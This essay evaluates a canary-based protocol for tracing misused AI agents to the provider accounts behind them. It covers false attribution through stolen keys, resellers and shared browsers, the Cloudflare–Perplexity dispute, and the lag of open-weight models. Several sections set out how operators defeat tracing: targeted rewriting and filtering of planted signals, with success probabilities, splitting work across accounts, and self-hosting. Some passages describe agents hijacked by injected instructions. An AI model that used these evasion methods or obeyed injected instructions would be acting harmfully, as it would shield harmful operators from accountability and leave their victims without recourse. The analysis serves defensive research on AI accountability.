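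None of these tests used a real provider's logs. A provider's traffic includes people writing code, translating contracts and summarising meetings in many languages, and the false-positive rate in that mixture is unknown. It could be lower than in the tests, because a debugging session has little in common with a chat about a debt. A provider could measure it with fairly little effort by searching its own past traffic for signals that nobody had planted.

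### What has to hold for the protocol to work

The protocol needs a provider that hosts the model, keeps logs for long enough and can still connect each session to an account.

The provider also has to be honest. Chocron and colleagues assume that it processes requests faithfully and doesn't tip off the operator, and they exclude cases where the provider is compromised or working with the operator. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that this restriction matters in practice, because OpenAI was both provider and operator. OpenAI came forward, but a company in the same position that preferred to keep quiet could return no match, and the authority could not tell from the protocol whether an honest search had found nothing.

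The provider that runs the agent's model also has to take part. If it ignores such requests, any sessions that other providers return are false matches.

Someone with permission to make requests must also be able to put content in front of the agent and determine when the agent read it. That is plausible for the woman, whose correspondent answers at any hour. It would be harder for someone who learns of an agent only after it has finished, because the agent is no longer reading anything they could plant. The protocol cannot trace a past interaction that carried no canary unless, as Chocron and colleagues allow, a passage of the original text was long and unusual enough to serve as one.

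### What a match shows

The provider tests only what the model received. If the authority planted a random string that existed nowhere else, a match is strong evidence that the session read the planted content or a copy of it. With semantic canaries, the evidence is statistical. A match means that the session showed at least m of the chosen properties during the window, and its strength as evidence depends on how many unmarked sessions would have done the same.

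Even a perfect match can lead to a session that had no part in the harm. The woman's own email assistant might read her sent messages, or she might forward the exchange to a friend who pastes it into a chatbot for advice. Either session would contain the canary. A planted web page is more exposed, because any visitor's agent can read it, including a search engine's or a researcher's.

Reddit tried to rule out other readers when it suspected that the AI search company Perplexity was using its content without permission. According to Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies for allegedly using its content*, Reddit created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and says the content appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) compares this method to the marked bills used to catch bank robbers. These are allegations in a lawsuit,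 but the design is sound because a signal's reappearance proves more when there are fewer ways to reach the signal. Reddit also had an advantage that the woman lacks, because Perplexity publishes its answers under its own name.

An authority can take similar care by planting the signal in a private exchange and using a new string for each place. The provider's log also holds what the model wrote, so its staff could go beyond the protocol and check whether the matching session produced the debt message that reached the woman a few seconds later. Without that check, the match establishes only that the session received the planted string.

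## How tracing holds up against operators who resist it

A malicious operator who knows about canaries can run a program that alters incoming messages before they reach the provider. Chocron and colleagues define evasion as keeping the provider from finding a match while the agent still does its job to a standard the operator accepts. The second condition matters because an operator could defeat any trace by deleting every incoming message, but the agent would then be useless.

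The assumed opponent is a well-informed operator who knows how the protocol works, the full list of possible signals, how many the authority plants and how many the provider requires. The operator doesn't know which signals the authority picked, can't see the authority's request, can't alter the provider's logs after a call, and can't force an honest provider to return someone else's session.

Exact strings work poorly here, because rewording can destroy a code like RMA-7T4Q19 whether or not the operator recognises it as a canary. In the hacking tests, crude filters made the agent much less effective. It solved 46% of exercises with no filter, 27% when a filter stripped out anything that looked like an identifier, and 9% when the filter looked for canaries. Many strings still got through, especially those in filenames (90% with the first filter and 77% with the second), since the agent needs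 the right filename to fetch the file. Chocron and colleagues nonetheless expect more careful rewording to remove the strings while keeping the meaning, so they rely on semantic canaries against this operator.

### The argument for semantic canaries

The argument that tracing works against operators who resist it has three premises. First, the signals carry information that the agent needs for its task, so removing them makes the agent worse. Second, the tracing authority picks its signals secretly and at random from a long list of about equally common properties, so the operator doesn't know which to remove. Third, the planted signals look like ordinary content, so the operator can't spot and discard the marked messages. If all three premises are true, the operator has to either be traced or run a weaker agent.

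### Results by what the operator knows

Chocron and colleagues tested two kinds of rewriting. In generic rewording, a language model rephrases everything with no information about which signals might be present. In targeted rewriting, the model has the full list of possible signals and replaces each listed property with a different one. The table shows the share of marked cases the provider still found with five planted signals, at the same thresholds as before.

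| What the operator does | Web pages | Conversations | Hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Generic rewording | 96.2% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
| Targeted rewriting | 93.9% | 19.2% | 71.4% |

Generic rewording does little to prevent tracing except in conversations. Targeted rewriting is also far more effective in conversations than on web pages, which Chocron and colleagues attribute to length. A web page shows its purpose in its menus, headings, text and metadata, so some of the evidence survives rewriting, whereas a chat message may show a habit only once.

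That is probably only part of the explanation, because the operator in the conversation test also had a better tool. The provider's own detector identified which habits to remove from each message, while the rewriters in the other two settings had only a list of category names. The detector reads a model's internal activations, which a customer of a closed model can't see. The customer could train a substitute that works on text, but 19.2% may still be pessimistic for closed models.

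The test covered only 28 marked hacking sessions, so the true rate under targeted rewriting could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 85%. Generic rewording hid one extra session.

A provider can respond by requiring fewer matching signals. After generic rewording, requiring two of five instead of three raises the share of conversations found to 97.6%, but the search then flags 14.2% of ordinary conversations. Planting more signals also helps. With nine planted and two required, the provider found 92% of conversations after targeted rewriting. With four of the nine required, it found 47%, compared with 99.4% when nobody interfered. The small follow-up study, *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, also found that planting more signals than required helps. Its detector required two signals, and after generic rewording it found 47.5% of chats when two were planted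 and 78.5% when three were planted.

None of these experiments tested a rewriter trained specifically to fool the detector. In the related field of detecting machine-written text, *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* reports that detection by writing style worked against existing evasion methods, but not always against a new one built to defeat it.

### Does the agent need the signals?

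What an agent needs from its victim's messages depends on the task. An agent running a romance scam may well need the victim's emotional cues. The agent demanding money from the woman with the forty messages needs to know whether she will pay, but it can do without any Latin phrases or rhetorical questions in her replies.

The hacking tests fit the premise badly, because the researchers had to place the signals around the parts of the page that the agent needed. However, after targeted rewriting, the detector still found every planted sign of a charity, a local business or a specialist hobby, while the style of a school or a government office faded. Chocron and colleagues take this to mean that a rewriter can't remove a page's purpose and leave the page intact. But each of the three surviving signals was planted only 10 to 18 times, and the pages were hacking exercises to which the researchers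 had added the charity material. The result probably reflects the rewriter's limits more than the agent's needs.

Much of the harm that evasion does to an operator seems to come from rewriting messages, which damages other content. In conversations with nine planted signals, targeted rewriting made messages more than twice as long and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. An attempt to reverse the changes left only about 70% of the originals. A debt collector would need those details. The rewriter was Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model, and a stronger one would presumably lose less.

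If the operator uses a hosted model as the rewriter, that model receives the original message with the signals intact, and its provider can find the session when the authority asks. To avoid this, the operator needs a good rewriter on a private machine, and anyone who has one is some way towards running the whole agent there, where the protocol can't trace it.

### How much the secret selection protects

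Keeping the selection of signals secret matters in conversations. Chocron and colleagues searched marked conversations for a different selection from the one planted. With nine signals and five required for a match, only 1.9% of the conversations matched.

They also calculate how an operator would do by suppressing the same s properties everywhere, out of a list of n. The authority plants k signals and the provider requires m, so the trace fails if the operator removes at least j = k − m + 1 of the planted ones. Since the authority chooses at random, the chance of that is

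P(no match) = Σ C(s, i) × C(n − s, k − i) / C(n, k), summed over i from j to the smaller of k and s.

If 9 of 30 properties carry planted signals (n = 30, k = 9) and tracing requires at least 6 of those signals (m = 6), the operator has to remove at least four to prevent it. Suppressing ten properties at random succeeds with probability 4,739,890 / 14,307,150, or about 33%. To be certain of success, the operator has to suppress n − m + 1 = 25 properties, which leaves at most five planted signals.

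| Properties suppressed (of 30) | Chance that the trace fails |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 20 | 98% |
| 25 | 100% |

Evasion is easier than the figure of 25 suggests, because an operator who suppresses half the list already escapes tracing about four times in five.

The formula also assumes that the provider detects every planted signal that remains. In the tests, with the same nine signals planted and six required, the provider found only 79.0% of marked conversations when the operator suppressed nothing. If the detector missed signals independently at a rate that would explain this shortfall, suppressing ten properties would succeed nearly 80% of the time instead of 33%. But the formula also assumes that the operator removes every trace of the chosen properties, and the rewriters in the tests often failed to do that.

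In the hacking exercises, keeping the selection of properties secret seems to have done very little. An ordinary session triggered the detectors for about 6 of the 28 properties, but a marked session triggered about 25, far more than the handful the researchers had planted. With 25 triggered, a different random selection of five would also produce a match about 93% of the time. The marked pages also looked unusual enough that an operator could notice them without knowing the selection.

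Falahati and Golab's *Fragile by Design* proves a related limit for watermarks in a model's output. Under idealised conditions, no watermark can both survive rewording and go unnoticed. Chocron and colleagues face a similar tension with planted input, because a signal that appears all over a page is hard to rewrite but easy to see. The theorem doesn't cover planted input, however, and they don't claim that their signals are undetectable.

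### What evasion costs

The best-informed operator in the tests filters inputs instead of rewriting them. It runs the same detectors as the provider and discards any input that shows at least m properties from the full list. This blocks every possible match but also discards a lot of ordinary material, because the operator has to count all the listed properties while the provider counts only the chosen ones.

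At the stricter settings that Chocron and colleagues report, the operator would discard 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages and 42.7% of unmarked hacking sessions. At those settings, the provider wrongly flags only 0.20%, 0.23% and 1.80% of the same unmarked material, respectively, and finds 79.0%, 76.7% and 96.9% of the marked material when the operator does not try to evade detection.

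How much this hinders an operator depends on whether they can switch targets. Someone using an agent to harass a particular woman can't ignore most of what she writes, but someone scanning the internet for any website with a known flaw can skip nearly half of the sites. The hacking figure may also be too high, because marked sessions stood out so clearly that a narrower rule would probably have caught most of them.

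Rewriting can also damage an agent's output, but the measured damage comes from tests with more planted signals than the five used in the main recovery table, so it doesn't show how much damage accompanied the results there. Targeted rewriting cut the hacking agent's success from 39% to 17% of exercises with six signals, and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five, the agent solved 25.0% of exercises after targeted rewriting and 21.4% without it. That difference is one session in 28, which is noise, so the fall in recovery from 96.4% to 71.4% came with no measurable loss in success. Similarly, the damage to names and numbers in conversations comes from tests with nine signals, while the 19.2% recovery rate comes from tests with five.

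### Work spread over accounts and providers

Chocron and colleagues' formal description allows the operator to reroute content, but their experiments cover only rewriting and discarding it. The protocol counts signals within a single session, and real operators often divide their work. If an agent spreads its reading over several sessions, each session may have too few signals to reach the threshold.

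Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives many examples from misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Weapons developers split their work over many sessions to hide its purpose. A company with more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play about 4,700 invented people, another company's model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and an image model to make profile pictures. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI found that one group it had disrupted was the one Anthropic had reported.

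Dividing the work doesn't always prevent a match. In the dating scheme, Claude wrote the invented people's messages, so a signal in a victim's reply would probably have reached Anthropic's logs. The greater difficulty is that a match might have led to an account that would soon be gone, because the company running the scheme rotated through throwaway accounts and bought access from resellers.

Resellers can also put many people behind one account. Anthropic found one account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and spread traffic across Anthropic's service and other companies' clouds. Suspending accounts may not stop such an operator for long. After Anthropic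 banned the accounts behind a platform that served biology researchers in regions where it doesn't offer Claude, the platform's developer returned within days.

Others use stolen keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. One activist hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and Anthropic notes that the provider's records then link the activity to the key's rightful owner. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) reports that criminals harvest these keys in bulk. The protocol could work as designed and still identify the wrong person in these cases.

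### Whom tracing still catches

Tracing works best on negligent operators, because they aren't trying to hide. If a scheduling fault made a debt-collection agency's agent send the forty messages, nobody at the agency is rewriting the woman's replies, so even a plain reference code should be enough to find the session.

Many malicious operators are careless. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, so a good number of attackers use accounts that a provider can find, though the figure excludes any accounts Anthropic missed. Google reports that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to be an independent model, relied on commercial ones. Technically skilled operators can also be careless. One member of a data-theft group built a system to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords but left the address of their own server exposed.

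Tracing also works to some extent against operators who would lose a lot by using a weaker agent. These include people who need exact names and amounts, people pursuing one particular victim, and people who want the most capable hosted models. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, which suggests that some attackers value capability highly. Such an operator may be reluctant to put a clumsy rewriter in front of the model.

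The authority has more than one chance to trace an agent that stays in contact. Suppose it plants a fresh selection of five signals in each of ten replies, and the provider still finds the session 19.2% of the time after targeted rewriting. If the attempts were independent, the provider would have about a 60% chance of finding the right account at least twice. An ordinary account that was active in all ten windows would match twice or more only about 1% of the time. The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since the same rewriter tends to miss the same things, but an operator who keeps writing to the woman has to evade the search every time. This method doesn't work on an agent that sends one message and never reads the reply.

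## False attribution: the wrong session, the wrong account, the wrong person

Tracing an agent to the wrong party can be worse than finding nobody, because an innocent customer may lose an account or have the police at the door. False attribution can happen even when the operator makes no effort to hide. The provider's search may return a session that never received the planted text, or one that received it but had no part in the harm. It may also return the right session under an account whose holder has never heard of the agent.

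### The wrong session

Chocron and colleagues report a strict setting for conversations in which the provider plants nine signals and requires six for a match. The provider found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly flagged 0.20% of unmarked ones. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, the search would flag about 20 unrelated sessions and at most one relevant one, so any given match would have about a 4% chance of being right. At the 10.6% false-positive rate for web pages, the same window would produce about 1,060 false matches, and any given match would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being right.

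A second search should help, because a session that matched by chance is unlikely to do so again. Let N be the number of active sessions, t the chance that the provider finds the marked session, and f the chance that it flags an unmarked one. If the authority keeps only sessions that match in every one of r independent searches, the share of surviving matches that are right is roughly

t^r / (t^r + N × f^r).

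For two searches at the strict setting, this is 0.624 / (0.624 + 0.04), or about 94%, but the right session passes both searches only 62% of the time.

The 94% figure assumes that the two searches are independent, and there is reason to doubt that. Some conversations show far more of the listed habits than others, which makes them more likely to match in both searches, whichever signals the authority draws. A conversation that shows six of the 30 habits will match at least six of a random nine about once in 7,000 draws, while one that shows 15 will do so in 21% of draws. If 100 sessions of the second kind were active in both windows, they would produce about 21 false matches in the first search, close to the 20 that the measured rate implies, and four or five of those sessions would match again in the second.

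| Search of 10,000 sessions | False matches expected | True matches expected | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, one search | 20 | 0.79 | 4% |
| Web pages, one search | 1,060 | 0.97 | 0.1% |
| Conversations, two independent searches | 0.04 | 0.62 | 94% |
| Conversations, two searches, 100 sessions with 15 habits each | 4.6 | 0.62 | 12% |

Chocron and colleagues measure the false-positive rate instead of deriving it, because knowing how common each property is doesn't tell them how often the properties occur together. However, the rates they report are for single searches. A provider could easily check a suspect session by searching it for a hundred random selections that nobody planted. If it matches 20 of them, its match with the real selection is very weak evidence that it is the right session.

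An agent may open a new session for each reply, so the authority would have to look for an account that matches twice, rather than a session. This also biases the search toward large customers, because they have many sessions. A company with 500 sessions in each window would match by chance in 63% of searches, and in two consecutive searches 40% of the time, even if every session behaved independently.

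The calculation also assumes that the agent uses the provider being searched. The authority usually has to ask every provider, and one that the agent has never used will still return about 20 sessions, all of them false matches. The authority therefore learns almost nothing from a provider's matches about whether it has asked the right company. If the authority thinks a provider has a one in ten chance of being the right one, a session there that matches in two independent searches has only about a 61% chance of being the right session.

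The provider's staff could read through the twenty candidates to find the session that wrote the debt messages, which would rule out most of the false matches. But they would also read about 20 strangers' conversations for every search, and more than a thousand at the web rate. That is a good reason to use an exact string whenever the operator seems careless rather than hostile.

### The session that only read the text

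Even a perfect match is evidence that a session was exposed to the planted text, not that it sent the messages in the complaint. A bystander's session can also be mistaken for the agent's. Suppose the woman with the forty debt messages forwards the exchange to her bank straight away, and a fraud analyst pastes it into a chatbot and asks what the collector is likely to write next. The analyst's session now contains both the planted text and a convincing demand for money, and a reviewer at the provider who glanced at it could easily conclude that it was the agent's.

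Wording and timing would distinguish the sessions. The real agent's session should contain the message the woman received, word for word or nearly so, written shortly before it reached her. The analyst's chatbot wrote something similar afterwards. This comparison can fail because an operator's software can reword a message after the model writes it. The provider also sees only the calls to its model, so it can tell that the model wrote an email and asked a tool to send it, but not whether anything was sent.

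Repeating the search might rule out a chance match, but it won't correct this error. If the woman's own email assistant reads all her outgoing mail, it will receive every canary the authority plants, so each repeated search will make it look more suspicious. The search may also match the authority's own session. Chocron and colleagues have a language model write the signals into the text, so this could happen if the authority uses a hosted model for that step and checks the result in the same session. The authority can avoid this by writing the text well before the window opens, and it should tell the provider about any account that it or the victim uses.

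### An account in the wrong hands

Now suppose the provider has found the right session and confirmed that the debt messages came from it. The account belongs to a chain of garden shops where nobody has ever sent a debt demand. A thief copied the key that lets the chain's software use the model and sold it to a service that rents out AI access. The woman's harasser subscribes to that service.

Every step of this story has a real counterpart. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on research by Google and its security arm Mandiant. They found that some criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool the stolen access and resell it. One of these services, Jet Night, offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. Someone who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 model calls in under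 eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges.

That is over 1,000 calls a minute on one account, presumably for many subscribers, so even a narrow time window would include several people's work. Jet Night has also announced outages, which the researchers attribute to victims revoking their keys, so a subscriber's agent may move from one victim's account to another within days. If so, an authority that required the same account to match twice would reject the right session.

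Asking the account holder may not help, because the holder may not know that someone else used the account. METR (2026), whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, disclosed that attackers had used one of its keys for three weeks in March and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR missed this because it was used to large volumes of tests and odd errors, and the model's developer had given it the credits for free, so no bill arrived. If a specialist in AI evaluation can miss use on that scale, a shop could surely miss an agent that writes forty messages a week.

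Large thefts are easier to recognise. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, describes three developers in Mexico whose monthly bill rose about 455-fold within two days, which is good evidence that somebody else was using their key. Google nevertheless told the press that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials, and the developers said it had offered them no reduction. The provider's rules make the account holder liable for the charges even though nobody believes the holder made the calls, so an investigator should not treat the billing record as proof of who made them.

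A guilty operator can falsely say that the key was stolen. A claim of theft is more believable if the customer reported it or revoked the key before hearing of any complaint, or if the harmful calls came from networks that the customer's other calls never use. The claim could be true even if usage didn't spike. According to Help Net Security, one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

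Keys can also serve many people with the owner's consent. OpenCode makes a programming agent, and its Console service stores a team's provider keys and uses them for every member's requests. The provider sees one key, so only Console's records could show which member made a request. When attackers broke into an old Console system in October 2026, they reached keys belonging to some of its customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that 1.4% of users were affected, and UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users* adds that some found unauthorised charges of more than $1,000. OpenCode called the attack an attempt to copy AI models by collecting their answers, but experts doubted that anyone had shown this. The providers knew at once whose keys were involved, but not who had used them or why.

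Not everyone who buys resold access is a criminal. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass requests on to official models without regional limits, that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. An audit of three found evidence that some did not deliver the model they advertised. An operator who cooperates fully may therefore unknowingly name the wrong model, and the authority will then send its request to a company that never handled his traffic.

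### From many accounts to one organisation

Some operators create accounts in bulk instead of stealing them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy legitimate customer could reach. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests made for training with those of unrelated customers. Anyone who traced a single account in that network would have found an invented customer, and might have blamed one of the three companies for an unrelated customer's request.

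Anthropic learned more by examining the accounts together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same actors.

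Matching an account to an employee's profile is a better way to identify a person than reading the name on the account, because someone who registers with false details would have to disguise everything else as well. Outsiders can't check the match, though, since Anthropic published its conclusions and not the underlying records. A match could in principle mean that the employee acted alone, but that is unlikely for Moonshot because its campaign ran to more than 3.4 million exchanges.

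A later accusation identifies the responsible party less precisely. In a June 2026 letter to US senators and White House officials, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. (Lawfare gives the number of accounts as more than 25,000.) Anthropic describes the operators as "affiliated with" Alibaba, which could mean employees following instructions, a contractor, or a reseller with Alibaba among its customers. Each would call for a different response.

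### Hijacked agents

Tracing can correctly identify the account and the person running the agent even when somebody else caused the harm. If the agent follows hidden instructions on a web page, for example, every check described so far would confirm the operator as the source, because the session received the canary and wrote the harmful requests, and nobody stole the key.

The theft of METR's key began with something close to this. One of its researchers ran agents on a server whose login page had silently stopped checking logins because of a software flaw. The attacker found the server and got one of the agents to reveal its key by typing a request into the agent's own interface, rather than by hiding text on a web page. But a record of that session would show METR's agent, on METR's account, giving away METR's credentials.

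Such a record would also clear the operator, since the outsider's instruction has to reach the model to have any effect and the provider will have logged it. The protocol could miss it, though, because it searches a narrow window around the moment when the agent read the canary, and the agent may have picked up the instruction hours earlier or carried it over in its saved notes. An investigator who has found the account should ask the provider to preserve the whole session, and the earlier ones that fed it, before anyone suspends the customer and the logs expire.

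Operators of hijacked agents, like negligent operators, are easy to trace because they aren't trying to hide. Many of the people the method finds most reliably therefore never intended the harm, and a provider that suspends accounts on a match alone will suspend theirs first.

### What an internet address proves

Courts faced a similar risk of blaming the wrong person long before AI agents, in lawsuits over film downloads. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company sued a man after someone used his internet connection to share its film. He ran an adult care home, where residents and visitors could use the connection. A US federal appeals court held that being the registered subscriber was not enough, by itself, to support a claim that he was the infringer.

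The ruling concerned what a plaintiff must allege to keep a copyright suit alive, so it doesn't bind a judge looking at an AI provider's records, but its reasoning carries over fairly well. An account with a payment card and a login reveals more about its holder than a shared connection does, but a key, unlike a home connection, can be copied to any number of machines. Either record is a good reason to ask the holder questions.

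Agents also make addresses less informative. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* describes Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, whose agent appears to fetch pages from the user's computer, so the website receives the request from an ordinary household address. An attacker can get a similar effect by breaking into someone else's systems. In a case that Google's investigators described in September 2026, somebody broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of agents there to harvest credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) indicates that the agents' traffic came from the victim's addresses, so the address and the cloud account would both have led to the victim.

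### Cloudflare, Perplexity and the third company

A public dispute from August 2025 shows how hard it can be to decide between rival attributions, even when both sides are large companies with good records. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, published *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) after customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages even though they had blocked both programs it openly uses to fetch them.

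Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and set them to refuse all automated visitors. It then asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared programs, requests arrived falsely labelled as coming from Chrome on a Mac, from changing networks and from addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated that there were 3 to 6 million of these undeclared requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones. It said it had identified the crawler using machine learning and network signals. When it ran the same test on ChatGPT, the requests stopped once they were blocked.

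Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed the wrong company. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, it said the 3 to 6 million requests were "unrelated traffic from BrowserBase", a service that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only for specialised tasks, and for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It offered another explanation for the accusation, also quoted in PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, which was that Cloudflare wanted publicity. It also said its software fetched pages because users had asked about them, and so wasn't crawling in the usual sense.

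Cloudflare's post makes two claims, one better supported than the other. There is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages it had been told not to fetch. Hardly anyone else could have known that the test domains existed, and Cloudflare says that when it blocked the undeclared browser, Perplexity's answers became vaguer. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* notes that the company's longer reply doesn't dispute this charge and argues instead about what to call the activity. Perplexity's defence is also compatible with the charge, since the visits to the test pages could have been among its 45,000 daily requests through Browserbase.

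The claim about volume depends on the fingerprint, and Perplexity's objection deserves more weight here. If Perplexity's figures are right, at least 98% of the traffic came from other people. A fingerprint built from visits to the test sites might identify Perplexity, or a rented browser that Perplexity shares with many others. TollBit lists Browserbase among the services whose browsers normally look standard to websites, and Browserbase says in *Billions of agents, one internet* that hundreds of enterprises use it. Cloudflare doesn't describe its signals in enough detail for an outsider to tell which of the two it had found.

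As a control, Cloudflare could have rented a Browserbase browser, visited a fresh test domain, and checked whether its system labelled the visit as Perplexity. If it did, the 3 to 6 million figure would not be a usable measure of Perplexity's traffic. Browserbase's customer records would have been better evidence. Given the addresses and times of the visits to the test domains, plus a random sample of the disputed millions, Browserbase could have counted how many came from Perplexity's account. Perplexity could have released its Browserbase invoices to test the 45,000 figure, though they would not show whether it had other undeclared routes. Cloudflare's post includes neither the control nor a list of addresses that others could check.

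Perplexity probably read the test pages through an undeclared browser, based on the published evidence, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of the larger traffic was its own. Cloudflare acted on both claims by removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots and adding rules to block the undeclared crawler for all its customers, including those on free plans. Those rules would also have blocked requests from any other company whose browser had the same fingerprint, and attributed them to Perplexity.

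A website can now confirm that a signed visit came from Browserbase, because Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Browserbase* lists the service as a verified bot that signs its requests. Cloudflare also classes its access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what the bot does. To learn which customer sent the visit, the website still has to ask Browserbase, and if that customer is Perplexity, it has to ask Perplexity whether a user requested the page.

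## Agents beyond the reach of provider logs

Each trace so far has ended in records held by OpenAI, Anthropic or Browserbase. An operator can avoid leaving such records with anyone, or use a company that deletes them early or won't share them. The protocol of Chocron and colleagues doesn't cover operators who avoid hosted models. How much this omission matters depends on how many harmful agents run without hosted models and what a tracer can still follow when they do.

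### Where the records go missing

A canary search still works when the operator rents an open-weight model, but the request has to go to the company hosting it. The host doesn't need to know who developed the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a model called Ox Alpha that became popular on OpenRouter and other platforms before the Chinese company Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash. Until then, the public didn't know whose model it was, but the platforms could still have looked up who was using it.

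When an operator downloads a model's weights and runs them at home, there is no provider session or account to trace. If the operator instead installs the model on a rented bare server, the rental company knows who pays for the machine but has no log of prompts to search, because the model is just another program the customer runs. A tracer who has already found the server can ask the company for the customer's name, but a tracer who has only a canary has no provider to search for it.

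Hosted models leave records, but providers may not keep them for long. Suppose a provider deletes its logs after 14 days, and the woman who received the forty debt messages complains on day 20. The records of most of the calls that wrote her messages are already gone, and if permission to search takes another week, the rest will be gone too. Planting a canary in a new reply creates a fresh record, but that record will also expire. The authority should therefore get permission to search before it plants the canary, so that it can search the logs within hours.

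A provider may also agree with a customer to store no prompts or answers (zero retention). A later search of that customer's sessions finds nothing, and the authority can't tell whether the agent never used that provider or its sessions weren't stored, unless the provider reports how many sessions it couldn't search. To avoid this, the authority could send its secret string in advance, and the provider could check calls as they arrive and keep only the account and time of any match. But the provider would then learn the string before the agent reads it, which is unwise if anyone there might warn the operator.

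The times of the calls can narrow the search even without their text. The woman's correspondent answers within seconds, so its account must make a call each time she writes. Suppose a provider has a million customers and a random 1% of them are active in any ten-second window. After four exchanges at unrelated times, the expected number of accounts that fit by chance is 0.01. In practice, large companies are active in every window, so they would all stay on the list, and the agent might belong to a customer of one of them. The method also requires a stored time for each call, which a monthly bill doesn't provide.

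A provider abroad that refuses to cooperate has the logs, so the refusal may only delay the trace. A court in the provider's country could order a search, and it would help if the authority had kept the exact signals and times. Open weights make such refusals easier to exploit. An operator who wants a closed model has to accept the company that sells it, but any company in any country can host an open-weight model, so the operator can choose an uncooperative host without settling for a weaker model.

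### Will harmful agents stay on hosted models?

Chocron and colleagues defend their scope by arguing that operators will mostly stay with providers, because hosted models are stronger and self-hosting takes money and engineering. They cite the espionage group that used Claude Code, a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies, and platforms that give scammers a ready-made system by connecting hosted models to phone lines. The market in stolen access also supports their argument, because criminals who pay about $60 a month to use someone else's hosted model evidently prefer it to one they could download for free.

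These cases are a biased sample, though. For the espionage group and the phone scams, Chocron and colleagues cite Anthropic's own reports on misuse of its models, and a provider can only report what passes through its computers. Suppose half of 1,000 active harmful agents run on private machines. If providers catch and publicise 20% of the hosted ones, and victims identify the model behind 1% of the others, the public will hear of 100 hosted agents and 5 self-hosted ones. About 95% of the known cases would involve hosted models, although the true share is 50%. Hugging Face's investigators could not determine whether their intruder used a hosted or an open-weight model, and most victims know less than those investigators did. Decoy servers that can be used to infer an attacker's model from its behaviour would give a fairer count, because they record attackers whether or not a provider has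 noticed them.

The argument also depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index designed for comparing models over time to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the first closed model to reach its score, Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own general index.

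Other measurements give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data, so public tests may overstate open models' abilities. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could reach nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to advanced chips and to the answers of American models, which they are widely believed to train on.

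In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were closing the gap with frontier models in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, likewise finds that model's hacking ability comparable to that of a Claude model released four months earlier. Estimates of the lag for its successor, GLM-5.3, range from about four months, by the US standards institute NIST, to six or seven, by Epoch AI's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

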